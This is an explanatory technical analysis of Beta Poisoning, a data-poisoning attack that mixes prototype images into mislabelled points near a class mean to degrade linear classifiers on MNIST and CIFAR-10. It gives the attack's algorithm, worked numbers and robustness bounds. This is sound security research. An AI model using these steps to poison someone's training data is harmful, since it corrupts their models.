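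Gulciftci and Gursoy reduced an MNIST dataset to the two directions in which it varies most and plotted clean samples, poison points and the mean of the target class. The poison points formed a tight cluster near the mean. This plot is weaker evidence than distances measured in the full space, because it shows only two of 784 directions and can hide differences in the others. Gulciftci and Gursoy say the poison points cluster there because combining representative samples leads to points near the mean and because the estimated likelihood is higher there. They expect other density estimates to be higher near the mean too.

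The second reason holds only for a class that forms a single cluster. Suppose a class has one feature and many samples, half at 0 and half at 4, like a digit that people write in two distinct styles. About half of all pairs are 4 apart and the rest coincide, so the average distance is close to 2. The density estimate is exp(−4/2) = 0.135 at the mean, which is also 2, and 0.500 at 0 or 4, so the attacker would put the poison points in one of the two clusters rather than at the mean.

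### Images with many features

A KDE is sensitive to its bandwidth when the data has hundreds or thousands of features. Carreira-Perpiñán calls this the method's most important weakness for finding clusters, because a tiny reduction in bandwidth can turn a single peak into many.

A simplified class shows how this could affect the attack. Suppose that N samples all lie at the same distance D from one another, which is possible with enough dimensions. The rule then sets h = D. If N is large, the class mean has a squared distance of about D²/2 from every sample, so the estimate there is about e^(−D/2). At a sample it is about 1/N + e^(−D). With 500 samples, the estimate is higher at the mean if D is below about 12.4, and higher at a sample if D is above that. Carreira-Perpiñán and a co-worker found that, for this arrangement, the mean and the samples are all peaks of the estimate at some intermediate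 bandwidths, so a search that only climbs may end at either.

Two MNIST images whose pixels typically differ by 0.3 are 8.4 apart. Two CIFAR-10 images with the same typical difference are 16.6 apart, because they have about four times as many features. The CIFAR-10 surrogate data also has fewer samples, about 250 per class, which lowers the limit on D to about 11. In this simplified picture, the attacker would find the class mean on MNIST but would do better on CIFAR-10 by copying a single photograph. Real photographs aren't equally far apart, and the densest position on CIFAR-10 is probably somewhere among the low-contrast ones, which lie closer to the mean. Still, the example is a reason not to assume that the class mean is the densest position on every dataset.

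The estimate also has no term for poison points the attacker has already made. An attacker who found the exact maximum every time would produce 100 copies of the same image. The poison points in the experiments differ because the attacker builds each one from a new random selection of samples.

### How far this is from the bilevel optimum

Cinà and colleagues illustrate their idea with two linearly separable Gaussian classes in two dimensions. They colour every position by the value of the attacker's objective, once for the bilevel problem and once for the density estimate. The best positions for the bilevel problem fill the bottom-left region of the plot, while the best positions for the density estimate lie where the target class is densest. They call their solution "counter-intuitive" because the attack did well in the experiments despite placing poison points far from the bilevel optimum.

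The earlier one-feature example, with two clean points at 1 (labelled +1) and two at −1 (labelled −1), gives an idea of what the attacker loses. Let the feature range from −4 to 4, as do both axes of the figure as it appears in Cinà's thesis. The bilevel attacker puts a poison point labelled −1 at 4, and the weight drops to 0. The densest position of the positive class is 1, and a poison point there lowers the weight only from 0.8 to 0.5. With m poison points at 1, training gives

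w = (4 − m) / (5 + m),

so it takes four of them to match the single point at 4. If the feature may only range from −1 to 1, both attackers choose the same position and do the same damage. The loss from using the density estimate thus depends on how much room the feature limits leave beyond the data.

A better density estimate locates the densest position more precisely, but that position may still be far from the one that does the most damage. The density estimate is therefore not an approximation to the bilevel objective, since an approximation would get closer to that objective with more computation. The 2021 paper does not prove a bound linking high density to high validation loss. The case for the density objective rests on experiments and on an argument about the limits of linear classifiers.

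### Other kernels and other distances

*Beta poisoning attacks against machine learning models* (Gürsoy, Kara and Köprücü, 2022) extended the attack from the Gaussian kernel to arbitrary kernels and norms. A norm is a rule for measuring the length of the difference between two points, such as Euclidean distance. The paper combined Gaussian, Laplacian, Epanechnikov and logistic kernels with three norms. Changing the kernel could make the attack significantly more or less effective, especially against linear models. Non-linear models such as neural networks withstood both the original attack and the extended one.

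The kernels differ in how the height of a heap falls with the distance r from its sample. The table gives their usual forms, scaled to a height of 1 at the sample, and applies them to the square of four samples with h = 2.276. The two estimates can be compared only within a row.

| Kernel | Height at distance r | Estimate at the centre | Estimate at a corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | exp(−r²/h) | 0.415 | 0.344 |
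| Laplacian | exp(−r/h) | 0.537 | 0.530 |
| Epanechnikov | 1 − (r/h)² if r < h, otherwise 0 | 0.614 | 0.364 |
| Logistic | 4 / (e^(r/h) + 2 + e^(−r/h)) | 0.909 | 0.838 |

All four kernels give the highest density at the centre here, though the Laplacian does so only narrowly. It peaks sharply at each sample, which makes each corner in this example a small local maximum, so a search that starts close to a corner would stay there. With hundreds of samples, the combined effect of the others would normally outweigh a single sharp peak.

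Changing the norm can reverse the result. A common alternative to the Euclidean distance is the sum of the absolute differences in each feature. By this measure, the average distance between the four samples is 2.667. With this bandwidth, the Laplacian estimate is 0.472 at the centre and 0.542 at a corner. With this kernel and norm, the centre is the lowest point of the square at any bandwidth. Density estimates therefore don't always draw poison points towards the mean, even for a small, symmetrical class.

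The kernel also affects whether the search can begin. The Epanechnikov kernel is zero beyond distance h, so at any position farther than h from every sample, the estimate and its slope are both zero, and an attacker who starts there has no direction to follow. The Gaussian kernel never reaches zero, but its slope becomes extremely small at large distances. This may partly explain why Gürsoy and colleagues found that the kernel matters, since a search of limited length can end in different places under two kernels even when their density estimates peak at the same point.

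## Building the poison point from existing samples

An attacker who searched for the densest position pixel by pixel would have 784 numbers to adjust for an MNIST image and 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. Cinà and colleagues cut this to 30 or fewer by mixing each poison point from existing images. The attacker draws k samples of the target class at random from the surrogate data. These samples, x₁ to x_k, are the prototypes, and the poison point is their weighted sum:

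x_p = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β_k x_k

Imagine k projectors that throw pictures of fours onto the same wall, each with its own dimmer. The attacker never paints a pixel directly and only turns the dimmers, which are the coefficients β. A coefficient can also become negative, in which case its picture darkens the wall, which no projector could manage. The attacker's problem is now

maximise P(Σ β_i x_i | y_t) over β,

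where x_lb ≤ Σ β_i x_i ≤ x_ub.

Cinà and colleagues describe the saving on MNIST as optimising 15 out of 784 variables. The 15 variables are prototype coefficients, not selected pixels, and changing one changes every pixel in which its prototype has ink.

### The published algorithm

To make one poison point, the attacker goes through these steps:

1. Draw k prototypes at random from the target class.
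2. Give each coefficient a random starting value between 0 and 1.
3. Combine the prototypes into x_p.
4. Clip x_p, which means setting any feature that exceeds a limit to that limit.
5. Compute the likelihood P of x_p with the density estimate.
6. Compute the gradient of P with respect to β and add 0.01 times this gradient to β.
7. Repeat from step 3 until P changes by less than 0.00001 from one pass to the next.
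8. Combine and clip once more, and attach the poison label y_p to the result.

The attacker chooses new prototypes and new coefficients for each poison point. No poison point depends on any other, so an attacker with several computers could make them in parallel. The same images appear in different mixtures, since a set of 100 poison points with 15 prototypes each takes 1,500 draws from about 500 fours, or about three draws per image on average.

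### One step in numbers

Take the earlier class of four samples at the corners of a square, with h = 2.276. Suppose that the attacker draws the prototypes (3,1) and (1,3) and the starting coefficients 0.8 and 0.6. The first poison point is

x_p = 0.8·(3,1) + 0.6·(1,3) = (3.0, 2.6),

and its likelihood is 0.368. The slope of the density estimate at this position is (−0.095, −0.038), so the likelihood would rise if both features became smaller. By the chain rule, the slope with respect to a coefficient is the dot product of this vector with the coefficient's prototype:

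∂P/∂β₁ = 3·(−0.095) + 1·(−0.038) ≈ −0.324

∂P/∂β₂ = 1·(−0.095) + 3·(−0.038) ≈ −0.209

The attacker adds 0.01 times these values and gets β = (0.7968, 0.5979). The poison point moves to (2.988, 2.591) and its likelihood rises to 0.370. Further steps move β towards (0.5, 0.5), where the poison point is at the centre of the class, (2, 2).

The search stops just short of the centre. A small step raises the likelihood by about the learning rate times the squared length of the gradient. With a learning rate of 0.01, the first step raises it by about 0.0015, and the loop ends once the squared length falls below 0.001, because a step then adds less than 0.00001. In this example, that takes a little over 200 steps and leaves the poison point near (2.2, 2.0), where the likelihood is 0.414, compared with 0.415 at the centre. The attacker therefore loses almost nothing by stopping early. But the stopping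 point depends heavily on the learning rate. At a rate of 0.00005, the first step would raise the likelihood by less than 0.00001, so the loop would end almost where it began.

The change of variables also affects the path the search takes. Increasing both coefficients by 0.1 raises each feature by 0.4, but increasing one and decreasing the other by 0.1 changes each feature by only 0.2. The search therefore corrects the overall size of the mixture faster than the balance between the prototypes. When the loop ends, the error along the diagonal of the square has shrunk to about an eighth of its starting value, while the error perpendicular to it has shrunk only to about half.

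### How many prototypes the attack needs

Cinà and colleagues varied k from 2 to 30 with a poisoning rate of 15%, using a linear SVM with C = 1. They tested on fours and zeros from MNIST, and on frogs and ships from CIFAR-10. More prototypes generally made the attack stronger. They judged 15 enough for MNIST and 30 best for CIFAR-10.

The attack might have done more damage on CIFAR-10 with 40 or 60 prototypes, since 30 was the largest number tried. This test also measured accuracy on the surrogate data, which the attacker had used to build the poison points, whereas the main experiments used separate test images. That probably makes little difference with several hundred surrogate images, because the densest region of the surrogate fours should be close to the densest region of fours in general.

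A simple calculation suggests why CIFAR-10 needs more. Return to the simplified class in which all samples lie at the same distance D from one another and h = D. An equal mixture of k samples lies at a squared distance of about D²/(2k) from the class mean, because averaging cancels more of the individual differences as k grows. The kernels of all the other samples then add up to

e^(−D/(2k))

times their value at the mean. With D = 8.4, the earlier figure for MNIST images whose pixels typically differ by 0.3, this factor is 12% for two prototypes and 76% for 15. With D = 16.6, the matching figure for CIFAR-10, it is 2% for two prototypes, 57% for 15 and 76% for 30. Twice the distance requires twice the prototypes. The close agreement with the experiment is partly luck, since real images aren't equally far apart and Cinà and colleagues measured accuracy rather than density. Still, it suggests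 that k should grow roughly with the square root of the number of features, which would support their expectation that the method remains practicable for larger images.

By the same calculation, with D = 8.4 and k = 15, each poison point lies about 1.5 from the class mean. Two poison points mixed from different prototypes lie about 2.2 apart, compared with 8.4 for two genuine samples.

### What the mixture can and cannot reach

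A mixture of k prototypes can only reach points in their span, a flat space of at most k dimensions that passes through the origin (for images, the all-black picture). In the four-sample class, the prototypes (3,1) and (1,3) span the whole plane, so the attacker can still reach the point with the highest likelihood. With (3,1) as the only prototype, the attacker could reach only its multiples, the best of which is about (2.62, 0.87), with a likelihood of 0.354 instead of 0.415. On MNIST, 15 prototypes leave at least 769 of the 784 dimensions out of reach. This matters little to an attacker who only wants to get near the class mean, but it would limit a bilevel attacker, whose best point may lie far from any mixture of ordinary images.

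The coefficients need not be positive or add up to one, which can help the attacker. With the prototypes (3,1) and (3,3), an ordinary weighted average always has a first feature of 3, and the best such average is (3,2), with a likelihood of 0.378. Free coefficients let the attacker choose β = (0, ⅔) and reach the centre. But they can also push features past their limits, whereas a weighted average of valid images is always valid. The attacker therefore has to clip the features, after which the image is no longer an exact mixture of its prototypes.

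Clipping also limits the saving in computation. The squared distance between a mixture and a sample x is

‖x_p − x‖² = Σ_i Σ_j β_i β_j (x_i·x_j) − 2 Σ_i β_i (x_i·x) + ‖x‖².

The dot products stay the same throughout the search, so an attacker could compute them once and then work only with the coefficients. With 15 prototypes, each distance would take about 15 multiplications instead of 784, plus a first term that all samples share. But the formula no longer holds if any pixel is clipped. The published algorithm instead rebuilds the full image on every pass and compares all 784 pixels with every sample of the target class. Having fewer variables doesn't make each pass faster, although the search may need fewer passes. Cinà and colleagues did not report a version that optimises the pixels directly, so their experiments don't measure how much time the mixture saves.

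### An unexplained starting point

Clipping causes a more serious problem at the start of the search. Suppose both features in the four-sample class may range from 0 to 4, and the coefficients for (3,1) and (1,3) are both 2. The mixture is (8,8), which clips to (4,4). A small change in either coefficient still gives (4,4), so the likelihood stays at 0.110 and its gradient with respect to β is zero. If the attacker ignored the clipping when computing the gradient, β would start to move in the right direction, but the clipped point would still be (4,4) on the next pass. The likelihood would not have changed, so the stopping rule would end the loop.

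Two prototypes with coefficients between 0 and 1 can't produce this exact case, but 15 prototypes come close. Their starting coefficients average 0.5 and add up to about 7.5, so the first mixture is about 7.5 times as bright as an ordinary four. A pixel that is fully bright in three of the prototypes has a 5/6 probability of reaching the upper limit. After clipping, the first poison point is a thick white blot that covers most places where several of the fours have ink.

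The likelihood of such a blot is tiny. Suppose 200 pixels are clipped to 1 and average 0.4 in the class mean. These pixels alone put the blot at least 8.5 from the mean. With D = h = 8.4, a typical sample lies at a squared distance of about 107 from the blot and contributes exp(−107/8.4), or about 0.000003, to the density estimate. This is already below the threshold of 0.00001. The first step would hardly change the likelihood, and an attacker who followed the published rule exactly would probably end up with the blot.

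The paper doesn't explain this. The real program evidently works differently, because Gulciftci and Gursoy got their tight cluster of poison points by running the original code with its default parameters. In their tests, a cutoff distance between 5 and 7 from the mean of the target class perfectly separated the poison points from genuine samples with the same label, so all the poison points were closer to the mean than the blot in the example. The program may rescale the starting coefficients, require a minimum number of steps or use a different stopping rule, but the published descriptions mention none of these. Gulciftci and Gursoy repeat the random start, the learning rate and the threshold in their own account of the algorithm without remarking on the difficulty.

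Dividing the starting coefficients by their sum would be an easy fix. The first point would then be a weighted average of the prototypes, within the limits and already near the class mean. In the simplified class with D = 8.4 and k = 15, it would lie about 1.8 from the mean, compared with 1.5 for an equal mixture. It is therefore unclear how much the optimisation contributes. An attacker could average 15 random fours, label the result "zero" and skip the density estimate. Cinà and colleagues compared their attack with label flipping and bilevel attacks, but not with this method, so their results don't separate the benefit of optimisation from the benefit of averaging.

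The stopping rule could also add to the differences between kernels that Gürsoy and colleagues found. A typical sample would contribute about 0.29 to the blot's likelihood with a Laplacian kernel, compared with 0.000003 with a Gaussian kernel, so a Laplacian search with the same threshold might continue where the Gaussian search stops.

Cinà's doctoral thesis restates the algorithm with small changes. The pseudocode there clips the poison point a second time after each change of β, which has no effect on the search because the next pass begins by computing the same clipped mixture again. The pseudocode also stops when the poison point "remains unchanged", while the accompanying text keeps the threshold of 0.00001 on the likelihood. In the four-sample example, the likelihood rule stops the search near (2.2, 2.0), but the pseudocode's rule would let it continue to (2, 2). The thesis also gives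 the starting coefficients as d random numbers, one per feature, although there are only k coefficients. This is clearly a slip, but it would confuse anyone implementing the algorithm from the text.

Neither the paper nor the thesis states which k the main experiments used. The test of k suggests 15 for MNIST and 30 for CIFAR-10. Gulciftci and Gursoy don't give the default value in the code. Anyone repeating the experiments would therefore do better to start from the released program and record its settings than to rely on the pseudocode.

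## Why mislabelled points inside a class harm a linear classifier

Cinà and colleagues say that a point labelled "zero" does damage where the fours are densest because linear classifiers perform badly when labels are wrong, and the poison points make the training data "no longer linearly separable". Gulciftci and Gursoy repeat this explanation. The 2021 paper illustrates it with a two-dimensional picture but doesn't prove it. A proof is easy when the data have few features, but it fails for CIFAR-10, where each image has far more features than the training set has images.

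### No flat boundary fits a mislabelled average

Take a weighted average of samples x₁, x₂ and so on, with weights λ_i that are not negative and add up to 1. A linear classifier gives this average the score

f(Σ λ_i x_i) = w·(Σ λ_i x_i) + b = Σ λ_i (w·x_i + b) = Σ λ_i f(x_i).

A linear classifier's score for a weighted average of points is the same weighted average of their scores. If every four in the training set has a positive score, every weighted average of those fours therefore has one too. These averages make up the convex hull of the fours, so the hull lies on the positive side of the boundary. If a poison point in the hull is labelled "zero", any linear boundary must misclassify either that point or at least one genuine four.

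The proof doesn't establish which of the points the classifier misclassifies. If it misclassifies only the poison point, the attack has made the data inseparable without doing any harm.

### Six samples on a line

Suppose the data has one feature. Class A has samples at 1, 2 and 3, class B has samples at −1, −2 and −3, and the attacker adds m poison points at 2 with the label B. The original boundary at 0 misclassifies only the m poison points. A boundary between 2 and 3 classifies the poison points correctly but misclassifies two of the three A samples, those at 1 and 2. The original boundary makes fewer errors with one poison point, the two boundaries tie with two, and with three or more the boundary with the fewest errors lies between 2 and 3.

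If a large class is spread evenly around its centre, a boundary just past the centre misclassifies half the class, so the attacker needs more poison points than half the class. When both classes are the same size, that number of poison points is 20% of the final training set. Cinà and colleagues generated 100 poison points against about 200 images per digit, which is at this threshold.

An SVM's hinge loss depends on how far a point is on the wrong side, not only on whether it is misclassified, so the boundary begins to move with the first poison point. The table gives the exact SVM solutions for the six samples. Each solution is the same for every C from 0.5 upwards.

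| Poison points at 2 | Weight w | SVM boundary | A samples on the wrong side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | none |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.5 | none |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | none, but the sample at 1 lies on the boundary |
| 3 | 0 | none | all three |

With three poison points, the weight drops to zero and every input gets a score of −1, so the SVM assigns everything to class B. This is worse than the best boundary, which makes two errors. At the old solution, w = 1 and b = 0, each poison point has a hinge loss of 3, for a total of 9. When every score is −1, the total is only 6, because the poison points have no loss and the three A samples have a loss of 2 each.

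The table also shows that inseparability alone does not determine how much the classifier is harmed. One poison point at 2 makes the data inseparable, yet the SVM still classifies all six clean samples correctly. One poison point at 10 also makes the data inseparable, but it reduces the weight to zero on its own because its hinge loss at the old solution is 11. As in the earlier one-feature example, one distant point has the same effect as several central ones.

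### More dimensions than points

The hull argument holds only if the poison points lie in the convex hull of the victim's training data. The attacker mixes them from surrogate data, so they are likely to lie in the hull of the surrogate samples. This hull nearly coincides with the victim's when there are two features and hundreds of samples, but the two hardly overlap when there are thousands of features.

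The simplified class from the earlier sections, in which all samples lie at the same distance D from one another, gives an idea of the gap. Take D = 16.6 as before for CIFAR-10, 150 training images of frogs, and a poison point that mixes 30 surrogate frogs equally. The nearest point in the hull of the training frogs is their mean, and its distance from the poison point is

D · √(1/(2·30) + 1/(2·150)) ≈ 2.3.

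That is small compared with the 16.6 between two photographs, but it isn't zero, and a flat boundary can pass through the gap.

Cinà and colleagues cite Burges (1998), *A Tutorial on Support Vector Machines for Pattern Recognition*, for the limits of linear classifiers. Burges proves that flat boundaries can realise every possible labelling of a set of points if and only if the points are affinely independent, meaning that the directions from one point to all the others are linearly independent. Three points on a plane satisfy this condition unless they lie on one line, but four points never do. In n dimensions, up to n + 1 points can satisfy it.

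In the CIFAR-10 timing test, the victim trains on 300 clean images and 75 poison points, for a total of 375 points in 3,072 dimensions. In that many dimensions, a flat boundary can separate up to 3,073 affinely independent points, however they are labelled. Unrelated photographs are almost certainly affinely independent, and so are mixtures of different random selections of them. If so, a flat boundary can separate all 375 points by their assigned labels, including the false ones. The training data then remain linearly separable after the attack, so the 2021 paper's explanation that poisoning destroys linear separability can't be literally true for CIFAR-10.

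The count is less clear for MNIST. There are 500 points and 784 pixels, but pixels that are black in every image add no dimensions. The only setting where the explanation certainly works is the paper's two-dimensional illustration, which has many points.

### How a separable training set can still ruin the classifier

If a classifier's boundary fits every training point but the classifier still makes mistakes on new images, the boundary must be in the wrong place. A small model shows how this can happen. The model is derived from the SVM formula and is not a published result of Cinà and colleagues.

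Suppose every image has a shared feature, which is +1 for a four and −1 for a zero, and a private feature, which is 0.2 for that image and 0 for all others. The private feature represents the accidental details that distinguish one image from another. The training set has 200 fours, 200 zeros and 100 poison points labelled "zero" whose shared feature is +1, like a four's.

The SVM can use a private feature to correct the score of a single training image. Changing the score by t requires a weight of t/0.2 on that feature, which adds ½(t/0.2)² = 12.5t² to the regularisation term but removes C·t of hinge loss. Increasing t lowers the objective as long as 25t, the rate at which the regularisation term grows, is below C. The limit on t is therefore 0.04 when C = 1 and 4 when C = 100. Turning a score of +1 into −1 takes a correction of 2, which is possible within the second limit but not the first.

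With C = 1, the SVM thus leaves the poison points almost uncorrected and accepts their loss. The genuine fours outnumber them two to one, and the shared feature alone gives a four a score of 0.98. With C = 100, the SVM fits every training point. It then chooses the score s that the shared feature gives to a four so as to keep the corrections cheap. For poison points that are ordinary flipped samples, it minimises

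200·(1 − s)² + 100·(1 + s)²,

where the first term is for fours that need a score of 1 and the second for poison points that need −1. The minimum is at s = 1/3. A new four has a private feature that the SVM has never seen and that therefore has no weight, so its score is 1/3. It is still on the correct side, but much closer to the boundary.

A poison point from Beta Poisoning is harder to correct. In an equal mixture of 15 fours, each private feature shrinks to a fifteenth of its size, and their combined length is only 0.2/√15 ≈ 0.05. If no two poison points share a prototype, correcting each one is 15 times as hard as before, so the 100 in the formula becomes 1,500 and s falls to −0.76. In practice, 100 poison points drawn from 500 surrogate fours share many prototypes, so the SVM can correct several at once, and s is about −0.3. In either case, the SVM gives every training point its assigned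 label and classifies every new four as a zero.

With the poison, the classifier can fit the training data perfectly only with a very narrow margin, which extends less than 0.01 to each side of the boundary, compared with 1 without the poison. The boundary also depends less on the shared feature, the only one useful for classifying new images.

Real fours also vary in their shared features, so accuracy would fall gradually rather than all at once. Mixtures may do more damage than flipped samples because of the density of the region they lie in, but the model suggests a second reason. The classifier can easily memorise an image with many peculiarities as an exception, and averaging leaves a mixture with few.

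### Why weak regularisation makes the attack stronger

In the experiments, both SVMs and logistic regression were easier to poison with C = 100 than with C = 1. Cinà and colleagues cite Demontis and colleagues' explanation that strongly regularised classifiers have smaller input gradients. The input gradient measures how fast the score changes as the input changes. For a linear classifier it is the weight vector w, so a smaller gradient means smaller weights.

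This agrees with the private-feature model. A large C weakens the penalty on large weights relative to the penalty on training errors, so the SVM uses large weights to fit false labels. Inseparability alone would not explain any effect of C, because C does not affect whether a dataset is separable. In the example on a line, where the SVM has no spare dimensions, C made no difference from 0.5 upwards. The two examples probably show two parts of the same damage. The spread of a class along the main direction lets poison points shift the boundary even at C = 1, and the spare dimensions add to the harm when C is large.

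Cinà mentions in the thesis that other researchers used regularisation to weaken both availability and targeted attacks, and reports that well-chosen regularisation also makes classifiers more robust to backdoors. But stronger regularisation does not always prevent the harm. In the line example, three poison points at 2 reduce the weight to zero for any value of C.

### Which datasets resist availability attacks

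The examples so far have used convenient numbers. For real data, it can be very hard to compute exactly the most damage an attacker could do with a given amount of poison. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who changes training labels to get one chosen test point misclassified. They prove that measuring a dataset's robustness to this attack is NP-complete even for linear classifiers, and compute upper and lower bounds instead.

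For availability attacks, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, also derive a bound. Their attacker knows everything about the victim and may add up to ε poison points per clean point, anywhere in a permitted region. They found three properties of the data that matter, all measured along the weight vector w of the classifier trained on clean data:

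- Separability, Sep, is the distance between the class means: the absolute difference between the average of w·x over one class and over the other.
- Spread, SD, is the standard deviation of w·x within a class. To combine the classes, Suya and colleagues average their variances, weighted by class size, and take the square root.
- Size is the largest value of w·x in the permitted region minus the smallest.

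Doubling w would double Sep, SD and Size without changing any prediction, so Suya and colleagues compare datasets by the ratios Sep/SD and Sep/Size. Datasets with high ratios should be hard to poison.

Their main bound, written for the hinge loss, is

test error after poisoning ≤ L_clean + ε · (1 + Size),

where L_clean is the average hinge loss of the clean classifier on clean data. The proof is short. Every misclassified point has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the error rate of the poisoned classifier can't exceed its average hinge loss on clean data. Adding its loss on the poison points, multiplied by ε, can only make the total larger. Training chose the poisoned classifier because it minimises this total, so the clean classifier's total is at least as large. And the clean classifier's loss on a poison point is at most 1 + Size, provided its boundary passes through the permitted region.

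In the example on the line, if the feature may range from −3 to 3, the clean classifier has L_clean = 0 and Size is 6. With three poison points per hundred clean ones, the bound is 0.03 · 7 = 21%. For Beta Poisoning, we can replace the worst permitted position with the centre of the class, which has a score of 2 and therefore a loss of 3. This lowers the bound to 0.03 · 3 = 9%. But with 100 poison points per 400 images, ε is 0.25 and the same calculation gives a bound of 75%, which rules out very little.

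Suya and colleagues also solved a one-dimensional case exactly. The two classes are equal in size and follow Gaussian distributions with the same standard deviation σ, and the classifier's weight can only be +1 or −1. The best attack puts all the poison at the two ends of the permitted range, with each point on the wrong side for its label. If the range is wide enough, the attacker can reverse the sign of the weight, and an error rate of 2% becomes 98%. Otherwise the attacker can only shift the boundary. If the class means are 4 apart and the boundary shifts by 1, the error rises from 2.3% to 8.0% when σ = 1. When σ = 0.5, the same shift raises it only to 1.1%, because few samples lie near the boundary.

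To test the theory, they ran four strong attacks on several datasets, with three poison points per hundred clean ones. The attacks did similar damage on any one dataset, but the damage varied widely between datasets. These are the figures for a linear SVM under the best attack:

| Dataset | Error before attack (%) | Increase (percentage points) | Sep/SD | Sep/Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6 and 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
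| MNIST, 1 and 7 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Adult (census records) | 21.5 | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST, 4 and 9 | 4.3 | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish (images of dogs and fish) | 0.8 | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron (spam and other email) | 2.9 | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron without borderline emails | 0.2 | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

The ratios separate the robust datasets from the vulnerable ones well, and much better than the pre-attack error does. When Suya and colleagues removed the 3% of emails closest to the boundary, the pre-attack error fell almost to zero, but the dataset stayed just as vulnerable. The ratios don't rank every dataset correctly, since Dogfish has a higher Sep/SD than the digits 4 and 9 but the attack still harmed it more.

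Adult fits the pattern only because Suya and colleagues computed the ratios on test points that the clean classifier gets right. On all test points, Adult's Sep/SD falls from 9.65 to 1.45, close to that of the most vulnerable dataset, while the other datasets change much less. They left out the misclassified points because points that are already wrong can't add to the increase in error. That is sensible, but it makes Adult weaker evidence than it appears in the table.

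Two further experiments changed these properties directly. The first, on the digits 1 and 7, let poison pixels range up to 10 instead of 1, without changing the clean data. As the range widened, Sep/Size fell steadily from 0.23 to 0.02 and the error added by poisoning rose steadily from 2.4 to 15.6 points. This is good evidence that the size of the permitted region matters in its own right, although no real image has a brightness of 10. The second experiment replaced images far from the boundary with copies of images close to it. The added error rose from 2.4 to 8.1 points as Sep/SD fell from 6.25 to 4.55, but Sep/Size also fell, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of spread.

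The bound is loose. Even after a search for a classifier that tightens it, the bound allowed an error of 20.1% for the digits 1 and 7, where the best attack reached 3.6%. It can show that a dataset is safe, but a high value doesn't mean that an effective attack exists.

The Dogfish results are relevant to separability. With three poison points per hundred clean ones, error rose to only 6.5% on the clean training images but to 31.8% on the test images. The table shows a smaller increase because Suya and colleagues took both sets into account for this dataset. They attribute the gap to the small number of images, the large number of features, and the attacker's ability to see the test images and tune the attack to them. A Beta Poisoning attacker cannot see the test images, so the gap would probably be smaller. Even so, a poisoned linear classifier can evidently fit most of its training data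 and fail on new images, as in the private-feature model.

Suya and colleagues, who didn't test Beta Poisoning, report that their conclusions barely depend on the strength of regularisation. This seems to contradict the effect of C in the 2021 experiments, but Suya and colleagues used very strong regularisation for most datasets. It would correspond to a C of about 0.02 for a training set of 500 points, and less for a larger one, so their finding is weak evidence about what happens at C = 100. They also criticise earlier studies for testing attacks on heavily reduced versions of MNIST, which applies equally to the 400 training images used for Beta Poisoning.

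### Why a flexible model can wall off the cluster

A flat boundary can't treat one small region differently from its surroundings, but a more flexible model can. On the line, a model with several boundaries can assign a narrow interval around 2 to class B and leave the rest of the positive side to class A. With three poison points, it misclassifies only the A sample at 2, while the linear SVM misclassifies all three A samples.

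With many features, the poison points can lie in a separate region from the genuine samples. In the simplified class with D = 8.4 and mixtures of 15, the squared distance from the class mean is about 35 for a genuine four and about 2.4 for a poison point. The genuine fours therefore form a shell around the poison points, which lie near the mean. A model that labels everything within a distance of 3 from the mean as "zero" fits all the poison points and misclassifies no genuine four.

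A linear classifier could separate the mislabelled points from the surrounding fours if it had one more feature, the squared distance from the mean of the fours. It could then give low scores to images very close to the mean and use the ordinary features to tell the remaining fours from the zeros. A neural network can learn a similar closed boundary without being given that feature. This probably explains why Gürsoy and colleagues found the attack weaker against more complex, less linear models.

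A large C and a more flexible model both allow a closer fit to the training data, but they affect the rest of the space differently. A linear classifier can fit a poison point only by tilting a boundary that runs through all the data, whereas a flexible model can change its predictions near that point alone. Burges cautions that flexibility need not lead to poor performance on new data. The nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training point, can fit any labels provided no two points with different labels coincide, and it still often performs well.

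But a flexible classifier, such as nearest-neighbour, can still be harmed. In the same simplified class, a new four lies 8.4 from every genuine four in the training set but only about 6.1 from each poison point, because the poison points are in the middle. Its nearest neighbour is therefore a poison point, so the classifier labels it a zero. Real fours often have a close lookalike among the training images, so many of them would still be classified correctly. A model avoids harm from Beta Poisoning only if it limits the zero label to a small region around the poison points, and nearest-neighbour classification doesn't do that here.

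Neural networks that resist this attack can still be vulnerable to other availability attacks. Suya and colleagues cite other researchers' attack, which, again with 3% poison, raised the error of a small network on MNIST by 9.6 percentage points and that of a larger one on CIFAR-10 by 13.7. The three properties that work for linear classifiers predicted the opposite order, because CIFAR-10 had the higher ratios when measured on the features the networks had learned and so should have been harder to poison.

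## Measured effects on accuracy and computing time

Cinà and colleagues tested Beta Poisoning on two pairs of MNIST digits (4 and 0, 9 and 8) and two pairs of CIFAR-10 classes (frogs and ships, horses and ships). They attacked a linear SVM and logistic regression, each with C = 1 and C = 100, which gave 16 combinations of pair, classifier and C. They ran each combination five times and measured accuracy on 1,000 test images that the attacker had not seen. The victim trained on 400 images and the attacker had 1,000 surrogate images for each MNIST pair, compared with 300 and 500 for each CIFAR-10 pair.

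The Beta Poisoning experiments use the digit pairs from the 2012 experiments of Biggio and colleagues, and the two CIFAR-10 pairs that a linear classifier trained on clean data tells apart best. Choosing easy CIFAR-10 pairs makes sense because an attack can't have much effect on a classifier that is already close to guessing. But these tests don't show how the attack works on harder pairs, such as cats and dogs.

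The experiments compared Beta Poisoning with random label flips and two bilevel attacks, one by Biggio and colleagues for the SVM and one by Demontis and colleagues for logistic regression. The implementations of both bilevel attacks came from SecML, a public software library. Beta Poisoning was at a disadvantage to the bilevel attacks because they are white-box, while Beta Poisoning and random label flipping had access only to the surrogate data.

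### Accuracy

In all of these tests, accuracy fell steadily as the poisoning rate rose. Classifiers with C = 100 lost more accuracy than classifiers with C = 1. Beta Poisoning reduced accuracy about as much as the bilevel attacks did, and sometimes more when regularisation was weak. Cinà and colleagues found the same pattern on the photographs as on the digits.

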